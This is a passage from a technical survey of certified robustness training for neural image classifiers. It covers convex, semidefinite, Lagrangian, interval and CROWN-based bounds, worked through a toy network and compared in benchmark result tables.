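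In the toy network at ε = 1.5, J is −1 and the robust loss is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31, although the true worst-case loss is only about 0.47. A gradient step on J still avoids both of PGD's failures there. It needs no starting point that could land in the dead triangle, and it shrinks the hidden weights of both units, which also raises the true worst margin.

Wong and Kolter trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and HAR (smartphone sensor readings of human activity). The error bound in the table is the share of test inputs for which the method could not prove that the network answers correctly everywhere within the radius, so no attack within that radius can cause a higher error.

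| Data | ε | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, robust training | Error under PGD, robust training | Error bound, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(The paper's running text gives 42.09% for the SVHN bound.) The bound for the ordinarily trained network was 100% on all three image sets, meaning the method could not certify any test image. Robust training lowers clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but it more than doubles the clean error on Fashion-MNIST.

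The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues shows how loose the MNIST bound is. For a network trained this way with the same 4.11% error under PGD, presumably the same one, they found an exact error of 4.38%. Of the 10,000 test images, about 144 are therefore robust but not certified by the convex bound, which is a small gap for a method that needs so little computation.

The convex bound is far tighter on networks trained on it than on networks with random weights or ordinary training, because training adapts the network to the bound. Wong and Kolter found few unstable units in any layer of the trained MNIST network, and about 90% of the activations in its third layer were always off.

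Training also failed to converge from some random initial weights at ε = 0.1, so Wong and Kolter started with a radius of 0.05 and raised it over the first 50 of 100 passes through the data. Later methods kept a similar schedule.

### A semidefinite bound for one hidden layer

Raghunathan and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time, but they bounded the slope of the margin instead of the separate units. Moving from the original input to any other point in the box can lower the margin by at most ε times the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives found anywhere in the box. In a network with one hidden layer, these derivatives depend on the input only through the slopes of the hidden units, which for ReLUs are 0 or 1. Letting each slope sⱼ take any value from 0 to 1 gives

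largest fall in the margin ≤ ε · max Σ tᵢ Wⱼᵢ vⱼ sⱼ.

Here W holds the hidden weights, vⱼ is unit j's weight in the rival's score minus its weight in the correct class's score, and each tᵢ, between −1 and 1, is the direction in which input coordinate i moves. For the toy network, the expression to maximise is s₁(t₁ + t₂) + s₂(t₁ − t₂). Its maximum is 2, which gives the exact worst margin, 3.5 − 2ε.

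In general, however, this maximisation closely resembles an NP-hard problem on graphs, MAXCUT. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore borrowed the standard relaxation of MAXCUT, a semidefinite program. After rescaling the slopes to run from −1 to 1, it replaces each variable with a vector of length at most one and each product with a dot product. The new problem is convex, but vectors have more freedom than numbers. The toy expression becomes

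t₁ + ½[t₁(s₁ + s₂) + t₂(s₁ − s₂)].

The bracket is at most 2 with numbers but reaches 2√2 with vectors, when t₁ and t₂ are at right angles and s₁ and s₂ lie at 45 degrees between them. The total is then 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the bound on the margin is 3.5 − 2.41ε. This certifies the toy network up to a radius of about 1.45, which is better than the triangles' 1.17 but short of 1.75.

The semidefinite program does not depend on the image, so one solution per pair of classes applies to the whole data set. However, it lets every slope vary from 0 to 1, even when the unit is stable around a particular image. The triangle relaxation treats stable units exactly, but neither bound is always tighter.

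Solving a semidefinite program at each training step would be slow, and here again duality helps. The dual is a minimisation over a list of extra variables c:

min over c of D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(0, c).

M is a matrix built from the network's weights, D is its number of rows, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in the brackets, or zero if all are negative. Training minimises over the weights and the dual minimises over c, so gradient descent can update both together. Raghunathan and colleagues add this quantity, for each pair of classes, to the ordinary training loss. Any values of c give a valid bound, and at the end of training the bound was almost as good as the exact semidefinite solution. Computing that solution took about ten minutes per pair of classes, or around eight hours per network.

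On MNIST with ε = 0.1, a network of 500 hidden units trained with the semidefinite method had a clean error of 4.2%, an error of about 16% under PGD and an error bound of 35%. A network of the same shape trained on PGD examples had an error of 11% under PGD. Wong and Kolter's bound of 5.82% is much lower, but it is for a deeper convolutional network, to which the semidefinite method did not apply.

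### Learned dual variables

A neural network can estimate the dual variables if every choice of them gives a valid bound. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained two networks together. The predictor classifies images, and the verifier takes the predictor's activations and the correct label for each image and outputs dual variables for that image.

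Their bound comes from a Lagrangian relaxation. For a real input, each layer's output equals its function applied to its input. The relaxation drops these equations and, for each one, adds to the objective the mismatch between its two sides times a multiplier λ. Every mismatch is zero for a real input, so the maximum of the relaxed problem is at least as high as the largest amount by which a rival class's score can exceed the correct one. The relaxed problem also splits into one small problem per layer, many of which have closed-form solutions. This makes the method suitable for activation functions other than the ReLU.

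The toy network shows what a poor guess costs. Give the last layer its best multipliers and let both hidden units have the same multiplier ρ on the equation for their input. For ρ between 0 and ½, the bound on the margin works out as

3.5 − (4 − 2ρ)ε.

At ρ = ½, this bound equals the triangle bound, 3.5 − 3ε. At ρ = 0.4, the bound is still valid but looser, 3.5 − 3.2ε. At ρ = 0, the method reduces to plain interval arithmetic.

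The training loss is (1 − κ) times the ordinary loss plus κ times a penalty that grows with the relaxed maximum ζ. The paper prints the penalty as log(1 + ζ), which is undefined for ζ ≤ −1, so the intended formula is probably log(1 + e^ζ). Gradient steps on this loss tighten the verifier's bounds and make the predictor easier to verify.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Dvijotham and colleagues reached an error bound of 4.44% with a clean error of 1.20%. Their training took 6 minutes to match Wong and Kolter's result, which had reportedly taken 5 hours on a slightly slower graphics card. On SVHN at ε = 0.01, the bound was 37.56%. Their bound for CIFAR-10, which they believed to be the first useful one, was 73.33% at ε = 0.03, with a clean error of 51.36%.

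The learned multipliers accounted for only part of this. When Dvijotham and colleagues fixed all multipliers at zero, the MNIST bound rose from 4.44% to 5.00%, and the CIFAR-10 bound from 70.79% to 72.21% (with κ = 1, which ignores the ordinary loss). Training on some valid bound evidently mattered more than how tight the bound was, and the interval methods soon made this pattern much clearer.

### The cost of the intermediate bounds

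The main obstacle to training larger networks was calculating l and u. For a given layer, the term ε‖ν₀‖₁ requires every entry of ν₀ for every unit in that layer, which Wong and Kolter obtain by sending one vector through the network for each input coordinate. The term with l · max(0, ν) requires another vector for each unstable unit in the earlier layers. A CIFAR-10 image therefore takes 3,072 vectors for its input coordinates alone, and the total work grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Training even the small MNIST network took two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

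*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) replaced the exact sums with random estimates. If the entries of a vector R are independent draws from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, then the dot product ν₀ · R follows the same distribution scaled by ‖ν₀‖₁. The median of its absolute value is exactly ‖ν₀‖₁, so sending a few dozen random vectors through the network gives an estimate of the sum without computing every entry of ν₀. A similar estimate works for the unstable units because max(0, ν) = (|ν| + ν)/2.

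An estimate from random vectors can be too low, so the training loss is not a guaranteed upper bound. Wong and colleagues therefore compute the bound exactly after training, when gradients no longer take up memory. On the small MNIST network, training with 50 random vectors gave an error bound of 4.99%, against 4.48% with exact sums. Between their small and large CIFAR-10 networks, hidden units increase tenfold, from 6,244 to 62,464, and the time per pass through the data rises from 48 to 466 seconds, the linear growth they had aimed for. Their largest network, a residual network with 107,496 hidden units, took 1,685 seconds per pass.

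They also generalised the dual network to other activation functions and to skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to a later layer. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) derives straight-line bounds for smooth activation functions from a piecewise linear fit, and the resulting linear program is still sound but incomplete.

| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Clean error | Error bound |
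|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2/255 | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| Large | 2/255 | 31.28% | 46.59% |
| Residual | 2/255 | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| Small | 8/255 | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| Large | 8/255 | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| Residual | 8/255 | 71.33% | 78.22% |

At a radius of 2/255, more than half of the test images have a proof of robustness, which was a large advance. At 8/255, the residual network classifies fewer than 29% of unperturbed images correctly. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.3% of them correctly at that radius, but without a proof of robustness. The residual network also does worse than the small predictor of Dvijotham and colleagues at almost the same radius, although the comparison is rough because Dvijotham and colleagues used cropped images.

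At ε = 8/255, increasing the network's size hardly helps, and the large network does worse than the small one. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the term ε‖ν₀‖₁, which penalises large weights more heavily as ε grows, and report that many filters shrink to exactly zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, saw the same effect on MNIST as they raised ε from 0 to 0.3. From about 0.2 on, the weights of the layer they tracked began to shrink and the error bound rose. They also measured the speed and memory use of Wong and colleagues' method. With 50 random vectors on a small network, it was still 8 times slower than Zhang and Chen's combination of interval and linear bounds and needed 4 times the memory.

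Wong and colleagues' headline result for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is an error bound of 36.4%, lower than any in the table. It comes from a cascade, a chain of networks in which each later network handles only the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The proof of this bound has a gap. Suppose the earlier network gives an image the wrong label without a certificate, and the later network certifies the right one. A perturbed copy of the image may lie further from the earlier network's decision boundary, so that the earlier network certifies the wrong label and the copy never reaches the later one. Each certificate is correct for its own network, but the cascade's answer has changed within the 2/255 limit. The bounds for single networks do not have this problem.

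### Robust but unproven

For radii between 1.17 and 1.75, the toy network is robust but the triangle bound cannot prove it. A user who is only verifying the network gets the answer "unknown" and can pass the case to a slower verifier. Training, however, uses the bound to update the weights, so at ε = 1.5, where the bound is −1, it keeps changing a network that is already robust. If training scales down all the hidden weights together, the bound becomes positive only once they fall below 78% of their original size. If the training set also contains inputs from the rival class, this scaling weakens the units that recognise them.

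The same happens on real data. Dvijotham and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples at ε = 0.1. Its error under PGD was 4.66%, but the upper bound on its error was 100%. Tjeng and colleagues had used their exact solver to show that a similar adversarially trained network had a true error of at most 7.21%. If the two networks are as alike as they seem, nearly all the failures to prove robustness must be due to the relaxation.

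In a more controlled test at ε = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues applied the semidefinite bound and Wong and Kolter's linear-programming bound to two networks of the same shape, one trained on each bound. Wong and Kolter supplied the network trained on theirs.

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Semidefinite error bound | Linear-programming error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
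| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each network is provably robust on most of the test set, but the other method can prove robustness on almost none of it. A high error bound may therefore mean that the verifier doesn't suit the network. A fair comparison of two training methods has to use the verifier that suits each network, or an exact verifier.

Zhang and colleagues found an even wider mismatch using interval bounds, which are normally looser than Wong and Kolter's bound. They trained an MNIST network on interval bounds at ε = 0.3, then used the same method to certify an error of at most 10.68%. Wong and Kolter's bound gave 97.77% for the same network. The full triangle is never looser than intervals for the same l and u, because it lies inside the rectangle that intervals allow. Wong and Kolter's bound can be looser because it fixes α at u/(u − l) to make the backward pass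 linear. The lower line then falls below zero for negative inputs, so the bound allows a ReLU to have a negative output.

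## Interval bounds, 2018 to 2021

Intervals are the loosest relaxation in common use, because they record a lower and an upper bound for each unit and ignore every connection between units. Networks trained on them nevertheless reached lower certified errors than networks trained on convex bounds at most radii. (The certified error is the figure that the previous tables list as the error bound.)

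### A box through every layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the box of allowed inputs and computes a new box after each layer. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, Gowal and colleagues describe the incoming box by its centre μ and its radius r, which hold the midpoint and half the width of each unit's interval. The new box has

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The radius needs absolute values because each input may lie at whichever end of its interval moves the output further, so no two contributions cancel. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the interval:

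l′ = max(0, l) and u′ = max(0, u).

The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary forward passes. It needs no linear program, no dual variables and no separate pass for each hidden unit.

In the toy network, both inputs have centre 0 and radius ε, and every hidden weight is 1 or −1. Each hidden unit therefore receives an input with centre 0 and radius 2ε, and the ReLU turns the interval from −2ε to 2ε into one from 0 to 2ε. Subtracting both upper ends from 3.5 gives the bound

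3.5 − 4ε.

This certifies the network only up to a radius of 0.875, compared with about 1.17 for the triangles and a true value of 1.75. The interval for each hidden unit is exact, so all the error comes from adding them. The first unit reaches 2ε only at the corner (ε, ε) and the second only at (ε, −ε), but the bound assumes that both can reach 2ε at the same input.

### Equal pressure on every weight

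Let the first unit's input be p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ and the second's q₁x₁ + q₂x₂. The interval bound is then

3.5 − ε(|p₁| + |p₂| + |q₁| + |q₂|),

so a gradient step on it shrinks all four weights at the same rate. A step against the true worst point (ε, ε), by contrast, shrinks only the first unit's weights. As with the triangle bound, a step on the interval bound avoids the tie between the two corners and raises the true worst margin.

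However, the interval bound also penalises harmless weights. Suppose training shrinks only p₂ and q₂, the two weights on x₂, by the same factor. The true worst margin stays at 3.5 − 2ε as they shrink to zero, because on the right edge x₂ raises one unit by as much as it lowers the other, but the interval bound improves from 3.5 − 4ε to 3.5 − 2ε. Training on the bound therefore pushes the network to ignore x₂, which doesn't make it more robust and reduces accuracy if the rival class differs from the correct one in x₂.

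This is over-regularisation, meaning that training restricts the weights more than robustness requires. At ε = 1.5 the toy network is already robust, but if training scales down all the hidden weights together, the interval bound becomes positive only when they fall below 58% of their original size (78% for the triangles). A network can also adapt to a loose bound. In this example, the interval bound is exact once both weights on x₂ are zero.

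Gowal and colleagues saw signs of this pressure in their interval-trained MNIST network, where most of the weights in the first-layer filters were close to zero. They concluded that IBP "strongly limits the capacity of the underlying network". Filters trained with Wong and colleagues' convex method were even sparser.

### DiffAI and a recipe that worked

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev were the first to train a certifiably robust network on interval bounds, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018). Their method, DiffAI, uses abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on whole sets of values instead of single ones. DiffAI does this with a neural network and differentiates the result. The sets can take several shapes, including the plain box and the zonotope, which is tighter because it also records linear dependencies between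 units. DiffAI scaled to much larger networks than the semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues list its certified error on MNIST at ε = 0.1 as 3.4%, slightly below the 3.67% that Wong and colleagues had published.

A few months later, Gowal and colleagues showed that plain boxes could do far better with four main changes to the training procedure.

They removed the interval step for the last layer, which they call eliding the layer. The simple method bounds each class's score separately and then subtracts, so it ignores anything the two scores share. Suppose we add the first unit's value to both scores in the toy network, so that the correct class scores 3.5 + r₁ and the rival 2r₁ + r₂. The margin is unchanged, but bounding the scores separately now gives it a lower bound of 3.5 − 6ε. Subtracting the formulas first and then inserting the intervals restores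 the bound of 3.5 − 4ε.

They also changed the loss. DiffAI had used a softplus penalty, a smooth version of the ReLU, on each margin. Gowal and colleagues instead gave the correct class its lowest possible score and every rival its highest, and applied the usual cross-entropy loss to these pessimistic scores. The full objective is

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the pessimistic scores).

(Dvijotham and colleagues had used κ for the other weight.) κ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and decreases steadily to 0.5 or 0.

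At the same time, the radius rises from zero to its target. On CIFAR-10 this ramp took half of the 100,000 training steps. At ε = 0 the pessimistic scores equal the real ones, so training begins with an easy problem and the weights can adjust as the boxes grow. Without the ramp, no network at ε = 0.4 on MNIST exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network would score by classifying every test image as a one.

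Finally, they often trained with a larger radius than they used for testing. Their best MNIST networks for ε = 0.2 and 0.3 were trained at ε = 0.4, and the CIFAR-10 networks were trained at 10% above the test radius.

The new loss and the elided last layer helped small networks most. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the two together lowered the median certified error from 30.09% to 24.94% for the smallest network, but only from 18.32% to 16.33% for the largest. Larger networks apparently have enough spare capacity to make a loose bound tight without these changes.

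### The loosest bound comes out ahead

To compare their method fairly with the convex method of Wong and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues trained networks with both and checked all of them with an exact solver, allowing up to ten minutes per image. They counted an image as an error if neither the solver nor a linear program reached a result in time.

| Data | ε | Convex training: clean error | Convex training: certified error | Interval training: clean error | Interval training: certified error |
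|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.01% | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.92% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 18.10% | 37.96% | 14.82% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36.01% | 49.96% | 29.84% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.03% | 79.21% | 50.51% | 67.96% |

Interval bounds do much better than other methods at large radii and about as well at small ones. At 2/255 they do worse, with a higher certified error than the 46.11% Wong and colleagues had published for their residual network.

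The last row needs a correction because its network was also trained on a PGD loss, as Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues. Without that loss, the certified error was 72.91%, so IBP alone still beat the convex method at 8/255, but by about six points instead of eleven. IBP also benefited from network size, since the largest network, with 230,000 hidden units, was too big for the convex method. But Gowal and colleagues report that IBP also did better at equal sizes, except at 2/255.

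These results surprised researchers because a tighter bound estimates the worst-case loss more accurately, and so should guide training better. Both DiffAI and the learned verifier of Dvijotham and colleagues had seemed to confirm this. Intervals also certify almost nothing on an ordinary network. Earlier researchers had underestimated how far the weights would adapt during interval training. On the interval-trained MNIST network for ε = 0.3, intervals alone gave a certified error of 8.21% and the exact solver gave 8.05%, a difference of 16 images in 10,000. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. The difference was large only at 2/255, where intervals gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%. Adaptation explains how a loose bound can become tight, but not why it should train better networks than a bound that was tight from the start. Researchers worked on that question until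 2025.

IBP was also faster than PGD and the convex method. One pass through the MNIST training set with a small network took 1.5 seconds in ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD and two minutes with the convex method. This speed allowed Gowal and colleagues to train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified error at ε = 1/255 was 93.87%, better than the 99.9% of random guessing. But its clean error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% after ordinary training.

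Training for certificates also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the interval-trained network misclassified half of the clean images and 65.23% under PGD attack. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of clean images.

### CROWN-IBP: intervals plus one linear pass

Intervals work worst at the start of interval training, when the network's weights are random. Its boxes are enormous, and the loss computed from them is little help in improving the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that pure interval training frequently diverged and that its results varied widely with the network's shape and the training schedule. Their method, CROWN-IBP, adds a linear approximation of the network early in training and then phases it out.

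The linear part comes from CROWN, a verifier that Huan Zhang and others had published in 2018. CROWN works backwards from the margin, much like the dual network of Wong and Kolter:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace the output r of each unstable unit by a straight line in its input t. If the unit lowers the margin, use the upper line r ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l). If it raises the margin, use a lower line r ≥ αt.
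3. Express each t through the outputs of the layer before, collect the terms, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. The margin is now at least a · x + d for some list of coefficients a and a constant d. The minimum of this expression over the box is a · x⁰ − ε‖a‖₁ + d, where x⁰ is the original input.

Wong and Kolter's dual network gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN instead sets the lower line's slope, α, to 1 if u is greater than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines.

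In the toy network, both units lower the margin, so both get the upper line, and the result is again the triangle bound, 3.5 − 3ε. The x₂ terms cancel because the backward pass retains each unit's dependence on the inputs until the end, whereas intervals discard it after the first layer.

As in the convex methods, most of the computation goes into finding l and u for every hidden unit. For a network with L layers of n units, this makes CROWN about L · n times slower than a forward pass. CROWN-IBP instead takes l and u from intervals and runs the backward pass only for the final margins, which slows it down by at most a factor equal to the number of classes. Its bounds are looser than those of full CROWN but can be much tighter than interval bounds on an untrained network.

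The training loss uses a mixture of the two bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) · (interval bound) + β · (backward linear bound).

Any such average of two valid lower bounds is also valid. In the toy network, the average equals 3.5 − (4 − β)ε. Training lowers β from 1 to 0 while the radius rises, so the final phase is pure IBP. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference between the two bounds was large at the start of this ramp and close to zero at the end, by which time the weights had adapted to intervals. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where convex training had beaten interval training, they kept β at 1 throughout.

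On a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, training took 1,407 seconds with IBP, 4,137 seconds with CROWN-IBP and 51,145 seconds with Wong and colleagues' method using 50 random vectors. Training the largest CIFAR-10 network on four graphics cards took about 11 hours with IBP and about 25 hours with CROWN-IBP.

The table shows the lowest certified error that Zhang and colleagues reached with each method on the largest network.

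| Data | ε | IBP: clean error | IBP: certified error | CROWN-IBP: clean error | CROWN-IBP: certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.75% | 1.17% | 2.24% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.12% | 8.47% | 1.82% | 7.02% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 2.74% | 14.80% | 2.17% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 39.22% | 55.19% | 28.48% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 68.97% | 78.12% | 66.06% | 76.80% |

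The gain at 2/255 is partly due to the verifier, because Zhang and colleagues checked the CROWN-IBP network with the backward linear bound and the IBP network with intervals. On Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained network, an exact solver had certified 5.9 points more than intervals, so the real improvement is probably closer to four points than nine. CROWN-IBP only matches the convex method's published 46.11%, although with a lower clean error.

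CROWN-IBP's effect on stability is easier to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues trained ten small MNIST networks of different shapes at ε = 0.4, with no clean-loss term, the worst certified error was 37.42% with IBP and 24.56% with CROWN-IBP. The best errors were much closer, at 16.72% with IBP and 15.38% with CROWN-IBP.

Zhang and colleagues attributed over-regularisation to the convex methods, not to intervals. At small radii on MNIST, their networks even overfitted. One network trained with CROWN-IBP at ε = 0.1 had a certified error of 0.01% on its training images but 5.63% on test images. Adding an explicit penalty on the sum of absolute weights reduced the certified test error to 3.60%. This fits the toy formula, in which ε multiplies the pressure on the weights, so the pressure may be too weak to prevent overfitting when ε is small. It also means that sparse filters do not prove that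 a network is too constrained to fit its data.

### Loss fusion

The backward pass in CROWN-IBP has to bound one margin for each incorrect class, which means nine margins for CIFAR-10 and 199 for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced loss fusion, which removes this dependence on the number of classes.

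The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + Σ e^(−zⱼ)), where zⱼ is the margin over rival class j. CROWN-IBP bounds each zⱼ separately and then inserts these bounds into the loss. Loss fusion treats the sum as one more layer of the network and bounds it directly, so the backward pass starts from a single number however many classes there are. This requires a linear upper bound on e^(−z). The curve bends upwards, so the straight line between its values at the two ends of an interval lies above it in between.

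Xu and colleagues also wrote a software library, auto_LiRPA, that automatically derives linear bounds for a network of any structure, just as standard software derives gradients. Earlier researchers had worked out the bounds by hand for each type of network. They report that loss fusion made training two orders of magnitude more efficient and allowed the first use of linear bounds for training on Tiny ImageNet and downscaled ImageNet.

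In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) report a certified error of 84.14% for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion on Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified error was 66.62%, barely below the original CROWN-IBP's 66.94%. Loss fusion also saved little time on CIFAR-10, as one would expect with only ten classes. The average pass through the data took about 26 seconds on four graphics cards, compared with 28.5 seconds without loss fusion.

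### Shorter training

By 2020 a training step on intervals took little compute, but training needed thousands of epochs (passes through the data), mostly because the radius had to rise slowly. Shi and colleagues traced this to two problems.

The first is that the boxes explode in a new network. A linear layer with n inputs multiplies the average width of the intervals by n times the average absolute weight, and a ReLU then halves it, as it does in the toy network, where a width of 4ε becomes 2ε. From one layer to the next, the average width therefore grows by the factor

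(n/2) · E|W|,

where E|W| is the average absolute weight. Standard initialisation methods choose the random starting weights to keep ordinary signals stable, and for them this factor can be far above 1. With the common Xavier initialisation, it is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n and the factor is exactly 1.

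Interval training also switches off too many ReLUs. A unit that is off everywhere in the box has an output interval of width zero, which tightens the bound. In the toy network, subtracting 2ε from each unit's input would turn both units off and raise the bound to 3.5, but the network would no longer respond to its inputs. Units that are off for every input pass no gradient back, so training can't easily turn them on again.

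Shi and colleagues counter this with batch normalisation (BatchNorm), a standard operation that rescales the values in each layer to a stable mean and variance. BatchNorm moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, so units are less likely to end up on one side of it. Shi and colleagues added it to every layer, whereas earlier certified networks had used it in only some layers or none.

They also add two penalties while the radius rises. The first applies when a layer's average interval is wider than the average input interval by more than a set factor. The second applies when the units that are always on contribute far more or far less to the layer's mean or variance than those that are always off. Both penalties fall to zero as the radius reaches its target.

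On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they tested the parts separately with 160 epochs of training and averaged five runs for each setting.

| BatchNorm in every layer | New initialisation | Both penalties | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (none at all) | No | No | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Yes | No | No | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 52.45% | 66.34% |
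| Yes | Yes | Yes | 51.72% | 65.58% |

BatchNorm made the largest difference. The new initialisation didn't help by itself, although it follows most directly from the theory. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialisation makes the network's outputs vary too little early in training, when the radius is small and the process is still close to ordinary training. It did help in combination with the penalties.

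Their best run reached a certified error of 65.03%. A full run took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card. The earlier methods used four cards, and their total time across all four was 45 hours for IBP with 3,200 epochs, 101 hours for CROWN-IBP and 58 hours for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. On Tiny ImageNet, 80 epochs gave a certified error of 82.36%, lower than Xu and colleagues' result after 800 epochs.

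Plain IBP with BatchNorm in every layer achieved most of this saving without the new initialisation or the penalties. It took 2.4 hours and almost matched the 66.94% that CROWN-IBP had reached with 3,200 epochs. Even without BatchNorm, 160 epochs gave a lower certified error than Zhang and colleagues' 3,200-epoch IBP run, so the long schedules had probably been longer than necessary. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion did worse than plain IBP on the short schedule, at 69.67%. Rankings of these methods evidently depend on tuning, and researchers tuned both IBP and CROWN-IBP again in 2026.

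The clean accuracy of interval-trained networks hardly improved over these years. Gowal, Zhang, Xu, Shi and their colleagues trained networks with IBP or CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Those with the lowest certified errors misclassified between 50.5% and 54.0% of unperturbed images.

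## Adversarial training shaped by the network's linear pieces, 2018 to 2020

Interval training produced networks whose robustness could be proved, but with lower clean accuracy than PGD training, which gave no proofs. Between 2018 and 2020, four groups kept a gradient search in the training loop and also tried to influence the shape of the function the network learned. A ReLU network is linear on each region of the input space where no unit switches on or off, and two of the groups tried to enlarge these regions around the training data. A third group pushed the training loss towards a linear function, and the fourth ran the attack inside a relaxation of the hidden layers.

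### Linear regions

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) shows how to compute the linear region around any input. A forward pass records which units are on. Multiplying the layers' weights together, with zeros for the units that are off, then gives a linear formula for every unit's input and every score that holds throughout the region. The region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and on each face the input of some hidden unit equals zero.

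If the whole ε-box around an image lay inside one region, a single gradient-sign step would find the lowest value of each margin. The exact solver would never have to split, and the triangle relaxation would be exact because no unit would be unstable. Real boxes usually cross many regions. In the toy network, the regions are the four triangles of the box. They meet at the original input (0, 0), so even the smallest box around it contains part of each.

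### A penalty on unstable units

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, aimed to train networks that the MILP solver of Tjeng and colleagues could verify quickly. The solver needs an on-off variable for every unstable unit, and its linear programs grow with the number of nonzero weights. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept PGD training and tried to reduce the number of unstable units and nonzero weights.

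To get fewer nonzero weights, they added a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values and set every weight with an absolute value below 0.001 to zero. They also removed units that rarely switched. If fewer than 10% of the training images turned a unit on, they replaced its output with zero, and if fewer than 10% turned it off, they let its input pass through unchanged.

The remaining unstable units need a penalty that training can differentiate. The product sign(u) · sign(l) separates stable from unstable units, but it is flat almost everywhere and so has no useful gradient. Xiao and colleagues used a smooth substitute:

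F(u, l) = −tanh(1 + u · l).

F is close to −1 for a clearly stable unit and close to +1 for a clearly unstable one. The training loss is the loss on PGD examples plus a small weight times the sum of F over all units. The bounds l and u come from interval arithmetic, as in IBP.

In the toy network at ε = 1, each hidden unit receives inputs between −2 and 2, so

F = −tanh(1 − 4) = tanh(3) ≈ 0.995,

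which is nearly the maximum. The curve is also nearly flat there. Shrinking a unit's weights by 1% lowers F by only about 0.0008, whereas the same step lowers it by about 0.02 once the weights are half their original size. The penalty therefore acts mostly on units that are already close to stable. It also gives these two units no push towards "on" or "off", because adding a constant c to a unit's input changes u · l to c² − 4, which is flat at c = 0.

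The toy network is robust at ε = 1, but the penalty is still this high because it measures instability and does not depend on the margin.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Xiao and colleagues added their measures one at a time:

| Training | Clean error | Certified error | Unstable units | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 0.83% | 81% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on absolute weights | 1.00% | 17.83% | 505 | 22.0 s |
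| + small weights set to zero | 1.01% | 10.87% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + rarely switching units removed | 1.06% | 8.42% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 1.32% | 5.67% | 101 | 0.5 s |

For the PGD-only network, the solver ran on only 100 images, with a limit of one hour per image. For the other networks, the limit was two minutes per image. Images the solver did not settle in time count as errors.

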